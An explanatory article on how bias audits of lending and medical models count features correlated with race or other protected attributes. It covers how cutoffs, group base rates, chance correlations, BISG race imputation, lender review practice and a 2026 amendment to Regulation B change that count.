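# Counting Features That Correlate with Race as a Bias Audit, and How the Cutoff Changes the Count

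## How race-correlated features are counted

A bias audit checks whether a decision system, such as a model that scores loan applicants, works differently for different groups of people. One method examines the model's features, which can be data that developers supply, such as income or ZIP code, or quantities that the model forms in training. The auditor measures how strongly each feature is associated with a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, ethnicity or sex whose use in decisions the law restricts. The auditor then flags every feature whose association reaches a chosen cutoff, and the number of flags is the audit count. A typical finding would be that 23 of 140 features correlate with race at 0.2 or above.

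Auditors look at features because a model without a race column can still contain a good deal of information about race. Fagan (2025) points out in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* that a lending algorithm that ignores race may still reject people for having gone to a high school where attendance correlates closely with race. Many writers call such a feature a proxy, but they disagree on what qualifies. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, notes that some authors apply the word to any variable correlated with the attribute, and a count of correlated features is a count of proxies only in this loose sense. A stricter definition from the US Federal Reserve, which Nirek Sharma (2026) discusses in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, also requires that the variable predict the outcome only because of that association.

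### The procedure

The auditor starts by listing the features, and the total depends on what is treated as one feature. The UCI Adult dataset is a public extract of US census records. Nirek Sharma, who works for the lending platform Upstart, which funded the research, tested each value of its columns separately. The test flagged "Husband" and "Wife" as revealing sex, and countries of birth such as China, India and Vietnam as revealing race. Counting by column gives two flags (relationship and native country), while counting by value gives at least five. Sharma did not measure correlation, but the total depends on this choice under any measure.

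Next, every record needs a group label. Some files hold self-reported race. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) uses North Carolina's voter file, which has eight race codes, including "Undesignated", and a separate field for Hispanic ethnicity. Even with self-reported race, the auditor must decide whether to count voters who report being both White and Hispanic as White or as Hispanic, and whether to assign undesignated voters to a group or exclude them.

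Lenders mostly lack such records and estimate race instead, often with a method called BISG, which combines a person's surname with the makeup of the neighborhood. Using estimates can make a feature's link to race look weaker than it is. In Nirek Sharma's worked example, a range of feature values whose records are truly 95% group members appears to be 86%, because the estimator gives members a score of 0.9 rather than 1 and non-members 0.1 rather than 0. Errors in yes/no labels also shrink correlations. Suppose the labels are wrong for one person in ten, in both directions, and the errors are unrelated to the feature. For a group that makes up half the records, every correlation comes out a fifth too small, so a true 0.12 shrinks to just under 0.10. For a group that makes up 3%, it comes out nearly 60% too small, because most of the people with the group's label are not in the group. The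 assumption that errors are unrelated to the feature is doubtful for ZIP code, as Sharma notes, because BISG uses geography to produce the labels.

Then the auditor picks a measure of association. Correlation is the standard one, but other measures can order the same features differently. Tschantz finds so many defensible options that an auditor could go "proxy fishing", trying measures until many features look like proxies. Auditors can guard against this by fixing the measure and the cutoff before looking at the results.

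After choosing a measure of correlation, the auditor computes it for every feature and every group, comparing Black applicants with everyone else, then Hispanic applicants with everyone else, and so on. Ten features and five groups produce fifty correlations. Fagan observes that this was once slow but is now relatively easy with software, even for large datasets. The auditor then counts the features that reach the cutoff, either giving a separate total for each group or counting a feature once if it reaches the cutoff for any group.

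The mathematics doesn't determine a cutoff, and the same number can be strict on one scale and loose on another. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, used an association measure on which 0.05 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. Ritvij Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, a study of medical image models, used 0.05 as a threshold on the correlation of features with age and sex. A cutoff of 0.05 in an audit report means almost nothing unless the report names the scale.

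### Correlation and the count as a formula

The Pearson correlation, r, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relation. To calculate it, auditors multiply the feature's deviation from its average by the other quantity's deviation from its own average for each record. They then average these products over all records and divide by both standard deviations (the standard deviation is the usual measure of spread). The result lies between −1 and 1, where zero means no straight-line relation. Audits usually ignore the sign and use the size, |r|.

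Group membership is a yes/no matter, so the auditor codes it as 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. McGrath and Meyer (2006), in *When Effect Sizes Disagree*, define the point-biserial correlation as simply the Pearson correlation in this case, a quantity against a two-valued label. It reduces to

r = (M₁ − M₀) / S × √(p(1 − p))

where M₁ and M₀ are the feature's averages among members and non-members, S is its standard deviation over all records, and p is the base rate, the share of records that belong to the group.

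Fagan warns that Pearson's measure suits continuous quantities and that categories call for other tests. The warning matters for a feature such as occupation, where the codes 1, 2 and 3 have no order, so a correlation computed on them is meaningless. It matters less for a two-valued label, because the coefficient is then a rescaled difference between averages. An auditor can therefore split an unordered category into one yes/no feature per value, though this produces the longer list described above.

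Squaring r gives the share of variation that a straight line accounts for. A cutoff of 0.1 flags features that share at least 1% of their variation with group membership. For cutoffs of 0.2 and 0.3, the minimum is 4% and 9%. Correlations this weak would not let anyone guess a person's race from one such feature alone with much success. Most features cannot reach a correlation of 1.0. McGrath and Meyer cite a maximum of about 0.79 when the feature follows a bell curve.

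For m features with correlations r₁ to rₘ, the audit count at cutoff c is

N(c) = the number of features j, from 1 to m, with |rⱼ| ≥ c.

If the audit tests several groups and each feature may count only once, |rⱼ| becomes the largest value across the groups. The count equals m when the cutoff c is zero and falls by one each time c rises past a feature's |rⱼ|. When many features have similar correlations, a small change in c near those values changes the count a lot.

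The formula measures each feature separately, so it can miss features that predict race only in combination. Tschantz gives the example of two inputs whose product matches the protected attribute perfectly. If each input is +1 or −1 at random, neither correlates with the attribute on its own. The audit count would be zero, even though a model could compute the attribute exactly by multiplying the two inputs.

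### An invented example

The figures in this table are invented. Two lenders use the same ten features, but the group under test makes up half of the applicants at the first lender and 3% at the second. For each feature, the gap d is the group's average minus everyone else's, divided by the within-group standard deviation. Each feature has the same d at both lenders.

| Feature | Gap d | r if the group is 50% | r if the group is 3% |
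|---|---|---|---|
| Median home value in ZIP code | −0.90 | −0.41 | −0.15 |
| Credit score | −0.70 | −0.33 | −0.12 |
| Household income | −0.50 | −0.24 | −0.08 |
| Distance to nearest branch | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Length of credit history | −0.35 | −0.17 | −0.06 |
| Number of credit cards | −0.30 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| Share of card limit in use | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Time in current job | −0.15 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
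| Loan amount requested | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Hour of application | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

At the first lender, seven of the model's ten features correlate with race at a cutoff of 0.1, four at 0.2 and two at 0.3. Someone could therefore accurately report that most of the features correlate with race or that only two in ten do, depending on whether they wanted to alarm or reassure readers.

At the second lender, where the differences between the groups are identical, the count is two at a cutoff of 0.1 and zero at 0.2 and 0.3.

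### Why small groups get fewer flags

The difference between the two lenders comes entirely from the base rate. The spread of a feature over all records has two parts, the spread within the groups and the extra spread that the gap between them creates. Putting both parts into the point-biserial formula gives

r = d√(p(1 − p)) / √(1 + d²p(1 − p)).

The product p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when the group makes up half the records, and it shrinks toward zero as the group gets rarer. With d = 0.8, a gap that psychologists conventionally call large, r is about 0.37 at p = 0.5 and about 0.14 at p = 0.03. McGrath and Meyer's table shows the same effect. At d = 0.80, the correlation falls from 0.37 with an even split to 0.33 when one group has 75% of the records and 0.11 when it has 98%.

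The CBU statistics Wiki's *FAQ/baserat*, a help page from a Cambridge research unit, lists the gap between two groups that should count as large at each base rate. The gap is 0.80 when the groups are equal in size, 0.92 when the larger group makes up 75% of the total, 1.84 at 95% and 4.02 at 99%. All four gaps produce the same correlation, about 0.37. So if an auditor uses a fixed cutoff on r, the gap needed to flag a feature is five times as large when one group makes up 1% of the records as when the groups are equal in size.

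Group size also affects rules that don't use correlation. Nirek Sharma considers a rule that flags a feature when at least 95% of the records in some range of its values belong to group members. If the group makes up half the records, values in that range must be 19 times as common among members as among others. For a group of 3%, they must be about 614 times as common, and for a group of 80%, 4.75 times. Sharma proposes using the same ratio for all groups and letting the cutoff vary.

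Whether the measure should include the base rate depends on its purpose. McGrath and Meyer hold that neither r nor d is better in general. Members of a rare group are harder to identify, and r reflects that. But a bias audit is mostly about how the group's members are affected, and an applicant whose group scores 0.8 standard deviations lower is no better off because the group is small. That is a fair reason to report d next to r for each group, or to scale the cutoff to group size. The gap that gives r = 0.20 in an evenly split dataset gives only about 0.07 when the group is 3% of the data, so 0.07 would be the matching cutoff. However, a cutoff that low would also count features unrelated to the group.

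### Flags that arise by chance

Any sample shows some correlation between unrelated things. How much depends on the number of records, n. For a feature with no real link to the group, statisticians convert r to

t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

and look up how often chance alone produces a t that far from zero. With 400 records and a cutoff of 0.1, t is about 2.0, and an unrelated feature passes about 4.6% of the time. An audit of 1,000 unrelated features would flag about 46. With 100 records the rate at the same cutoff is about 32%, and with 1,000 records it is about 0.15%. The base rate does not appear in the formula, so (roughly, and less reliably when a group has only a handful of members) the same cutoff lets in unrelated features at the same rate for every group. Lowering the cutoff to 0.07 for the 3% group therefore has a price. With 400 records, 12 of them from the group, some 16% of unrelated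 features would pass.

A teaching example from East Carolina University shows how both problems can affect the same variable. The two groups are very unequal in size and the gap between them counts as large, yet r is only .192. With 104 records, chance would produce a correlation at least that big about 5% of the time. A cutoff of 0.1 would flag this feature and a cutoff of 0.2 would not, and there are too few records to tell which result is right.

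Testing several racial groups raises the chance of flagging an unrelated feature. If an audit tests each feature against four groups and flags it when its correlation with any of them reaches 0.1, that chance can be as high as 18% with 400 records.

One remedy is to measure how many features would be flagged by chance. The auditor leaves the features unchanged, randomly shuffles the group labels among the records, and repeats the count. Any feature flagged after a shuffle is due to chance, because the labels no longer belong to the people. After perhaps 1,000 shuffles, the average count gives a baseline, and the share of shuffles with a count at least as high as the real one estimates how likely chance alone is to produce a count that high.

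Shuffling the labels works better than multiplying 1,000 by 4.6% because it preserves the correlations among the features. Suppose the 1,000 features consist of ten groups of 100 near-copies. The average chance count is still 46, but the count will be zero about 62% of the time and 100 or more otherwise. A real count of 100 would then be almost no evidence against chance, though it would be overwhelming evidence if all 1,000 features were independent.

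Ritvij Sharma did this kind of recount for age and sex, rather than race, on learned features of RETFound, a model for retinal photographs. For each of seven diagnostic labels, Sharma took the 20 features that best predicted the label and counted how many were also among the 20 that best predicted being 60 or older. The overlaps totaled 14 across the seven labels, against an average of 1.5 over 1,000 shuffles. For sex, the total was 11 against 1.4. Sharma shuffled whole patients rather than single images. Most patients contributed both eyes, and treating two eyes of one person as independent would understate how high the count can go by chance. As Sharma acknowledges, shuffling also breaks the real connection between age and disease. A total far above the baseline therefore rules out chance but doesn't establish what causes the overlap.

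The other remedy is to correct for the number of tests. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted error rate by that number. In *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) tested 3,072 learned features of a hospital-records model for a link with survival and accepted only results with a p-value below 0.05/3072, about 1 in 61,000. For an audit of 1,000 features with 400 records, this correction gives a cutoff of about 0.20 on |r|. That cutoff makes even one false flag unlikely but misses many weak but real associations.

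The milder Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false flags among all flags. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the k-th smallest with a threshold of 0.05 × k/m, finds the last one at or below its threshold, and keeps it along with everything before it. Ritvij Sharma applied the procedure to 24 tests of whether removing age and sex information hurt diagnosis. Fifteen tests had a p-value of 0.0099 and passed. The sixteenth, at 0.040, exceeded its threshold of 0.033 and failed, as did another at 0.050. In *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026), which compared a medical language model's word predictions across eight combinations of race and gender, all 17 significant findings passed the same procedure.

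Neither correction replaces the cutoff. With 100,000 records, a correlation of 0.02 is far larger than chance would produce, but it accounts for only 0.04% of the variation. An auditor needs the correction to decide whether an association is real and the cutoff to decide whether it is large enough to matter. In large datasets, the cutoff almost entirely determines which features are counted.

### Inputs, reliance and learned features

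Audits that report "the number of features correlated with race" may be counting quite different things.

The simplest count is of available inputs, the columns that go into the model. It requires data, labels, a measure and a cutoff, but no model, so new data can change the count but retraining the model on the same data cannot. Tschantz notes that the training sample may contain different associations from the audit sample, so the count for last year's applicants may not hold for this year's.

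An auditor may instead count the inputs that a trained model relies on. A feature then has to both correlate with the group and influence the model's output, and influence has its own measure and cutoff. In the invented example, suppose the first lender's model gives no weight to ZIP-code home values or the number of credit cards. Seven inputs correlate with the group at the 0.1 cutoff, and the model relies on five of them. This count can change when the lender retrains on identical data, because a model can often get the same information from either of two correlated inputs, and random choices in training may determine which one it uses.

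Researchers can also count features that form inside the model. They often find these with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the model's internal activity as a few active features out of many. Sainsbury and colleagues turned 384 internal numbers of their model into 3,072 features, with 16 active at a time. The model never received race as an input, and the researchers took it from separate patient tables. A race count for any similar model needs outside labels too. Some studies rank the learned features instead of applying a cutoff. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), which examines mortgage decisions by a language model, ranks them by how much their activity differs between prompts about Black and White applicants after adjusting for credit score, income, loan size and county. The adjustment changes what the ranking measures, since a feature that merely follows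 income would rank lower.

When features are learned, training determines which features are on the list. Another training run may produce a different list, and feature 2,187 in the old list may have no match in the new one. In Sainsbury and colleagues' model, only 21% of the features recurred across three runs of the autoencoder.

A model can also learn many features that correlate with an attribute but rely on them little. Ritvij Sharma's retinal models encoded age, which is so strongly related to cataract that age and sex alone predicted the disease with a score of 0.725, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Sharma then compared 307 pairs of eyes with and without cataract, matched on the patients' age. In these pairs, age and sex no longer predicted cataract, but the models still scored between 0.955 and 0.961. Removing the age and sex information from their features caused essentially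 no loss of accuracy.

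## How US lenders sort variables by their link to race

US lenders have worked under federal discrimination law for about fifty years and have used scoring models for most of that time. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers home loans, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which Congress passed in 1974 and extended to race in 1976, covers credit in general. Lawyers distinguish two kinds of violation. Disparate treatment means deciding on the basis of race or of something used in its place. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that produces unequal outcomes without sufficient justification. Lenders review a model's variables mainly to prevent disparate treatment, and they test its results to detect disparate impact.

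*The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) is the first account of this work based on interviews. The researchers contacted more than 100 practitioners, and 35 people from dozens of organizations took part. By main role, they were 11 engineers, 10 people from third parties such as vendors, 7 lawyers and 7 regulators. Nobody came from a smaller lender or a state regulator, and people have reasons to leave things out when they discuss their employer's legal duties with researchers. The interviews are good evidence that certain practices exist but weaker evidence of how common they are.

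### Red, yellow and green lists

Reviewers usually start by reading through the proposed variables, removing any protected characteristic, and asking whether each remaining variable is intuitively related to creditworthiness. They then use statistics to find variables that are, in one lawyer's words, "highly correlated with a prohibited basis" ("prohibited basis" is the lending-law term for a protected attribute).

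A former regulator told Black and colleagues that institutions often sort variables into three lists. Modelers may not use variables on the red list, which would naturally include race and obvious proxies for it. Yellow variables need further analysis, and green variables have a clear and defensible relationship to credit. Because the lists concern inputs, a lender can apply them before training a model.

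Reviewers put a variable on the green list when they can explain its link to credit risk, but it may still correlate with race. At the first of the two invented lenders above, the correlation with group membership is −0.33 for credit score and 0.22 for distance to the nearest branch, so an audit with a cutoff of 0.2 counts both. A reviewer would probably make credit score green, because it is easy to explain why past repayment predicts future repayment, and make distance yellow or red despite its weaker correlation. The length of a red list is therefore a poor guide to the audit count. In the first stage of the review, reviewers rely on intuition to judge whether a variable predicts default independently of race or only because it tracks race. Data can help answer that question, and the Federal Reserve used data to try to answer it for credit scores in 2007.

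Some firms use judgment instead of statistics. One lawyer's firm often ran no statistical tests if a model's inputs were ordinary credit data or the usual application questions, partly because the firm wasn't sure what it would change in response. Other firms match the depth of review to the risk, reviewing models that decide who gets a loan or at what price more closely than models further from the customer. Firms also concentrate on race and sex. An engineer said they had little interest in working out tests for other protected attributes because regulators seemed satisfied.

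### The missing number

Black and colleagues give no figure for what counts as "highly" correlated. Participants blamed some of the variation between firms on regulators, who expected lenders to test their models but did not prescribe how. One engineer took this to mean that any reasonable method was acceptable. Another participant, with experience as both a regulator and an engineer, doubted they had ever seen two institutions test for bias and search for alternatives in exactly the same way. Without an official figure, each reviewer has to choose a cutoff by convention or by the strength of the statistical evidence.

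Some participants wanted regulators to set a threshold for how much predictive performance a lender should give up to get a less discriminatory model. One engineer said the job would be easier if the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer credit, issued guidance "with a number." This number was not a cutoff for correlation with race. Several companies accepted no loss in performance, while others allowed 1% or 2%. A third-party adviser described modelers who would reject an alternative that scored 0.49 on their usual measure because the original scored 0.50. The adviser thought this was inconsistent, since a firm might let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% over time before retraining it.

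It makes sense that the argument is about performance, because the performance threshold determines whether a lender has to change its model, while a correlation cutoff mostly determines which variables get a second look. Official numbers would also have drawbacks. Black and colleagues found that vague guidance let some firms try better methods and gave others an excuse to do the minimum. They suspect that a fixed list of approved methods would have discouraged those experiments.

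### The wall and drop-one analysis

At many lenders, the people who build models never see data on race. Risk managers call the builders the first line and the fair-lending staff who test the models the second line. An engineer said the two were separated because nobody wanted race or ethnicity to end up in a model. Where the separation is strict, builders don't see the test results either. If their model does badly on disparate impact, they are told only that they must change it, and have to guess which change would help. One engineer gave frustration with this arrangement as part of the reason for leaving a job.

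Some firms have loosened the rule. At one, model builders can use an automatic tool that estimates bias without showing them anyone's race. The firm limits the number of runs because a builder who ran the tool 150 times, changing the model a little each time, could begin to infer the demographic information. A tool that showed builders which variables correlate with race would raise the same concern.

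When a model shows too much disparity, the lender may look for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a model that performs about as well with smaller gaps between groups. Most participants reported that their main method was drop-one analysis, in which the analyst removes one input, retrains the model on the rest, and compares the new model's performance and disparity with the original's. The analyst then restores that input and repeats the process for each of the others.

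The figures below are invented. Performance is the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen borrower who repays above one who defaults. The adverse impact ratio is the group's approval rate divided by everyone else's, so 1 means equal rates.

| Model | AUC | Group approved | Others approved | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten features | 0.780 | 54% | 72% | 0.75 |
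| Without home value in ZIP code | 0.778 | 58% | 71% | 0.82 |
| Without credit score | 0.731 | 59% | 70% | 0.84 |
| Without hour of application | 0.780 | 54% | 72% | 0.75 |

Removing home value lowers the AUC by about 0.3%, so a lender that tolerates a 1% loss would accept the new model, while a lender that tolerates no loss would keep the old one. Removing credit score narrows the gap slightly more but lowers the AUC by over 6%, so both lenders would refuse.

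Drop-one analysis tests how a variable affects decisions, which a correlation cannot show. Its weakness is that it removes only one variable at a time. If home value, income and credit score carry much the same information, a model retrained without one of them can use the other two, so each removal may change little even though the three together produce most of the gap. Removing ten features one at a time requires ten retrained models. Trying every combination would require 1,022, and that number roughly doubles with each added feature.

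Participants knew about the problem. One called drop-one an old-school method that no longer works, although the former regulator said that companies tend to do nothing beyond it. A few firms instead build thousands of candidate models with different design choices and pick the fairest one that performs within their tolerance. Many lenders avoid methods that use race during training because they fear that this would count as disparate treatment, a reading of the law that Black and colleagues disagree with.

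### Estimating race from names and addresses

Mortgage applicants may disclose their race, but for other loans Regulation B, which implements ECOA, generally bars lenders from asking, except for self-testing. Many participants described BISG, the surname-and-address method, as the industry standard, and attributed this largely to a CFPB white paper that explained how to use it. One adviser said the method isn't perfect but everyone can agree on it. Black and colleagues add that its acceptance gives lenders a reason not to collect self-reported race even where they could.

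BISG stands for Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. For a person with surname s who lives in area g, the estimated probability of belonging to group r is

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′),

where the sum in the denominator runs over all groups r′. P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, usually from census tables. P(g | r) is the share of the whole group that lives in the area.

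Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are White, and a neighborhood contains 0.30% of all Black residents and 0.05% of all White residents. The estimated probability that a resident with that surname is Black is 0.4 × 0.30 / (0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.05), or 80%. If the same person moves to a neighborhood where the two shares are reversed, the estimate drops to 10%. The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race, which is wrong wherever relatives live near each other.

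*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* measures the errors. The researchers estimated the race of 1.85 million North Carolina voters in 100 ZIP codes, using a version of BISG that includes first names, and assigned each voter to the most probable group. Of the 433,825 voters who had reported being Black, the method labeled 65% as Black and 32% as White. About 74% of the voters it labeled as Black had reported being Black.

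If the errors are unrelated to the feature once true race is known, these counts imply that every measured correlation with the Black group is roughly 0.60 of its true size. A feature would then need a true correlation of about 0.165 to reach a cutoff of 0.1. For the Hispanic group the factor is about 0.75, so a feature can reach the same cutoff with a weaker true correlation.

Errors related to the feature can push the result either way. The researchers matched each voter to the average car-insurance premium for their ZIP code, age and gender. The quotes were for a standard driver with a clean record and good credit, so nothing else about the driver could affect the price. The table shows how many more dollars per month each group paid than White voters. For the middle column, the researchers gave every voter the average premium of their reported group and compared the groups by imputed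 race, which isolates the effect of mixing people from different groups.

| Group | Reported race | Mixing alone | Imputed race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |
| Others | 2.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 |

Mixing groups through mislabeling would by itself shrink every gap, because White voters with the wrong label pull the other groups' averages toward their own. With actual premiums, the gap for Black voters came out 29% too large, while the gaps for Hispanic and Asian voters came out 6% and 14% too small. Adjusting for age, gender and the ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment left the estimate for Black voters 31% too large. Labeling errors varied with the ZIP code's racial makeup. Even after the researchers accounted for racial makeup and economic conditions, the remaining errors were associated with the part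 of the premium that reported race did not explain.

These percentages come from insurance quotes and a method that also uses first names, so they don't carry over to loans. But auditors can't assume the direction of the error in lending either, so they may be wrong to treat imputed race as a measure that can only understate a link.

### Why testing an address against imputed race is circular

The problem is worst for variables such as ZIP code, distance to a branch and local home values. These depend on the address, which BISG also uses to impute race, so some of their correlation with imputed race comes from the method itself.

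In an extreme case, surnames provide no information about race, and two neighborhoods have 1,000 residents each, of whom 600 are Black in the first and 200 in the second. The true correlation between living in the first neighborhood and being Black is about 0.41. BISG gives everyone in the first neighborhood a 60% probability of being Black and everyone in the second a 20% probability. If the auditor assigns people to the more likely group, everyone in the first neighborhood is labeled Black and no one in the second is, so the correlation with address rises to exactly 1. Using the probabilities instead of labels also gives a correlation of 1, because the probabilities differ only by neighborhood.

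A variable that depends on race but is otherwise unrelated to neighborhood, with a true correlation of 0.20, would show a correlation of only 0.08 with the imputed labels. Using these labels overstates the address variable's correlation with race and understates the other variable's, so it can change the order of the features as well as the number counted. The distortion is smaller in practice because real surnames are quite informative about race, but a larger sample doesn't eliminate it.

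A lender that also makes mortgages could check its address variables against the race its mortgage applicants reported, although those applicants may differ from its other customers. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* discusses another option, in which a trusted third party holds the demographic data and runs the tests without telling the company anyone's race.

### The 2026 amendment to Regulation B

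For decades Regulation B recognized disparate impact under the name "effects test." A practice that harmed a protected group more than others could violate ECOA even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The lender's defense was that the practice met a legitimate business need and that no less disparate practice could reasonably meet it as well.

In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published in April, the CFPB deleted this language and wrote that the act does not provide for an effects test. Neutral criteria can still break the law, but only when they serve as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on protected characteristics. Unlike the two senses of "proxy" discussed earlier, this one depends on the lender's purpose.

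The legal argument is about ECOA's wording. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which forbids lenders and landlords to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The CFPB reads that phrase as referring to consequences and finds nothing like it in ECOA, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race. It also worries that disparate impact claims lead lenders to consider race to avoid liability. Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change. Opponents cited a 1976 Senate report stating that courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices, and they argued that intent is especially hard to prove when an automated model makes the decisions. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have held that ECOA allows disparate impact claims and two more have assumed so. The Supreme Court has not ruled on the question.

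The amendment took effect on July 21, 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organizations had sued in May but did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case. Written arguments run until January 12, 2027, according to the law-firm blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). Mortgage lenders still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The federal housing department has proposed rescinding its regulation on such claims, but a lawyer writes in National Mortgage Professional's *Marketing AI Is Where The Fair-Housing Bodies Are Buried* (2026) that the doctrine would survive because of the Supreme Court's decision. Some state laws also recognize disparate impact.

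The amendment changes the screening of inputs less than the testing of outcomes. Lenders drew up their red lists mainly to prevent disparate treatment, which remains illegal. They used drop-one analysis and other searches for fairer models to address the effects test, and outside home lending the federal credit rules no longer provide a basis for those searches. Neither the old text nor the new one set a correlation cutoff. Under the new text, a correlation of 0.4 is not in itself a violation, but a lender still may not choose a variable to exclude a group, even if the correlation is only 0.05.

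A lender that finds a strong correlation, has no credit-related reason for the variable, and uses it anyway may be creating evidence of intent. That risk gives lenders a reason to screen carefully, but it could also discourage them from screening at all. Before the amendment, a lawyer told Black and colleagues that testing without a legal mandate can add to a firm's legal risk. Some commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may keep using imputed race to check their compliance, and others asked it to state that statistical imbalances alone do not prove disparate treatment. The agency declined both requests because it considered the first too detailed for a regulation and left the second to the courts.

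## Six measures applied to the same features

No regulator has told US lenders how strongly a variable must correlate with race before they should treat it as a proxy, and correlation is only one possible measure. In a paper published in November 2026, Nirek Sharma proposes another and compares it with five established measures on the same features. Sharma's employer, Upstart, funded the work, has patent applications pending on the methods, and stands to gain if other lenders adopt them. Readers can still check the formulas and many of the figures.

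All six measures concern proxy capacity, which is how well someone could work out the protected attribute from a feature. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes proxy capacity from proxy use, the extent to which the feature drives a model's predictions. For example, a modern algorithm could probably tell a person's skin color from a photograph, but a face-recognition system doesn't necessarily use that information to anyone's disadvantage.

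Weerts and colleagues write about European discrimination law, where a link to only part of a group can be enough for a rule to count as discrimination. In one British case, a swimming pool let people in free once they reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men, so men aged 60 to 64 had to pay while women of the same age did not. This was sex discrimination even though the rule made no difference to most men. A measure that averages over all men and women could show only a weak link between sex and free entry. Cases like this are the main argument for looking at the values of a feature that reveal the most about group membership instead of the feature's overall association.

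### The highest share in any region

Sharma's test divides a feature's values into regions. For a category such as occupation, each value is a region. For a number such as income, the auditor can sort the records and cut them into, say, ten equal parts. The auditor then works out what share of the records in each region belongs to the group, takes the highest share, and flags the feature if that share reaches

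T = Bp / (1 − p + Bp).

Here p is the base rate and B is the required strength of evidence, which statisticians call a Bayes factor. The region's values must be B times as common among group members as among everyone else. The formula comes from Bayes' rule. The odds that a randomly chosen person belongs to the group are p/(1 − p), and learning that the person falls in the region multiplies those odds by B. Converting the new odds to a share gives T.

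By the same rule, a fixed 95% cutoff requires a B of 19 when the base rate is 0.5, about 614 when it is 0.03 and 4.75 when it is 0.8. A share of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, and the required B is 19 divided by the starting odds. Those odds are 1 for the group of 50%, about 0.031 for the group of 3% and 4 for the group of 80%. If B instead stays at 19 for every group, T is 95% for the group of 50%, 37% for the group of 3% and 98.7% for the group of 80%. Keeping B fixed avoids a problem with a fixed cutoff on correlation, which makes small groups harder to detect merely because they are small.

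### Five other measures

Researchers had already proposed each of the following for screening features.

- Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about group membership that comes from learning the feature's value.
- Cramér's V shows how far the counts for each combination of value and group depart from what unrelated quantities would produce, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- AUC, applied to a single feature, is the chance that a random group member ranks above a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.
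- Absolute correlation is |r|, the standard measure in audit counts.
- Distance correlation measures whether records that are far apart on the feature also tend to differ in group membership, which lets it pick up curved relations.

All five describe the dataset as a whole, while the regional test looks only at the region with the highest share.

### Three linked features

Sharma generated 10,000 records in which 20% of people belonged to the group, with five features whose link to the group was known. Two were controls with no link. In the "smooth ramp", the share of group members rises steadily with the feature. In the "local pocket", the share jumps in a single tenth of the records, just below the feature's average, and is flat everywhere else. The "rare value" is a yes/no feature that is "yes" for only 1% of records, most of them group members. A strength setting fixed how strongly the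 most revealing region pointed to the group, on the same scale as B. These are the results at a strength of 40.

| Measure | Smooth ramp | Local pocket | Rare value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest regional share | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Mutual information | 0.263 | 0.126 | 0.012 |
| Cramér's V | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| AUC | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Absolute correlation | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Distance correlation | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

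With B at 19, T is 0.826 and the regional test flags all three. An audit using correlation counts two features at a cutoff of 0.1, one at 0.3 and none at 0.7. One using mutual information also counts two at 0.1, but it flags the pocket instead of the rare value. Cramér's V and distance correlation both give three.

The pocket contains one tenth of the records but about 45% of the group. Correlation misses it because it lies near the middle of the feature's range, so members and non-members have almost the same average. The rare value covers so few people that its correlation could not exceed 0.20 even if everyone with a "yes" belonged to the group, so a cutoff of 0.3 could never flag it.

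The experiment favors the regional test because Sharma set each feature's strength through the share of members in its key region, which is what that test measures. Similar readings for all three features were therefore to be expected. If Sharma had instead built three features with a correlation of exactly 0.3, correlation would have been the consistent measure. The results show that the measures capture different things, and the auditor still has to decide which matters. The rare value applies to fewer than 5% of the group's members, so it matters much more if the worry is that a model could single out those few people than if it is how the group fares overall.

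At a strength of 19, the highest shares were 0.81, 0.78 and 0.74, so the regional test would have flagged none of the features, even though Sharma designed them to sit exactly at the cutoff. This is probably because the reported figures are the lower ends of margins of error, which Sharma recommends using instead of the raw shares. In practice, a feature therefore needs a true strength somewhat above B to be flagged, especially when its key region contains few records.

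### The census records

Weerts and colleagues used mutual information to score six columns of the UCI Adult dataset, which holds 48,842 census records. Relationship to the householder had the strongest link to sex, at 0.271, followed by marital status at 0.112 and occupation at 0.099. Native country had the strongest link to race, at 0.094. A cutoff of 0.1 would flag two columns for sex and none for race. Lowering it to 0.09 would add one column to each count.

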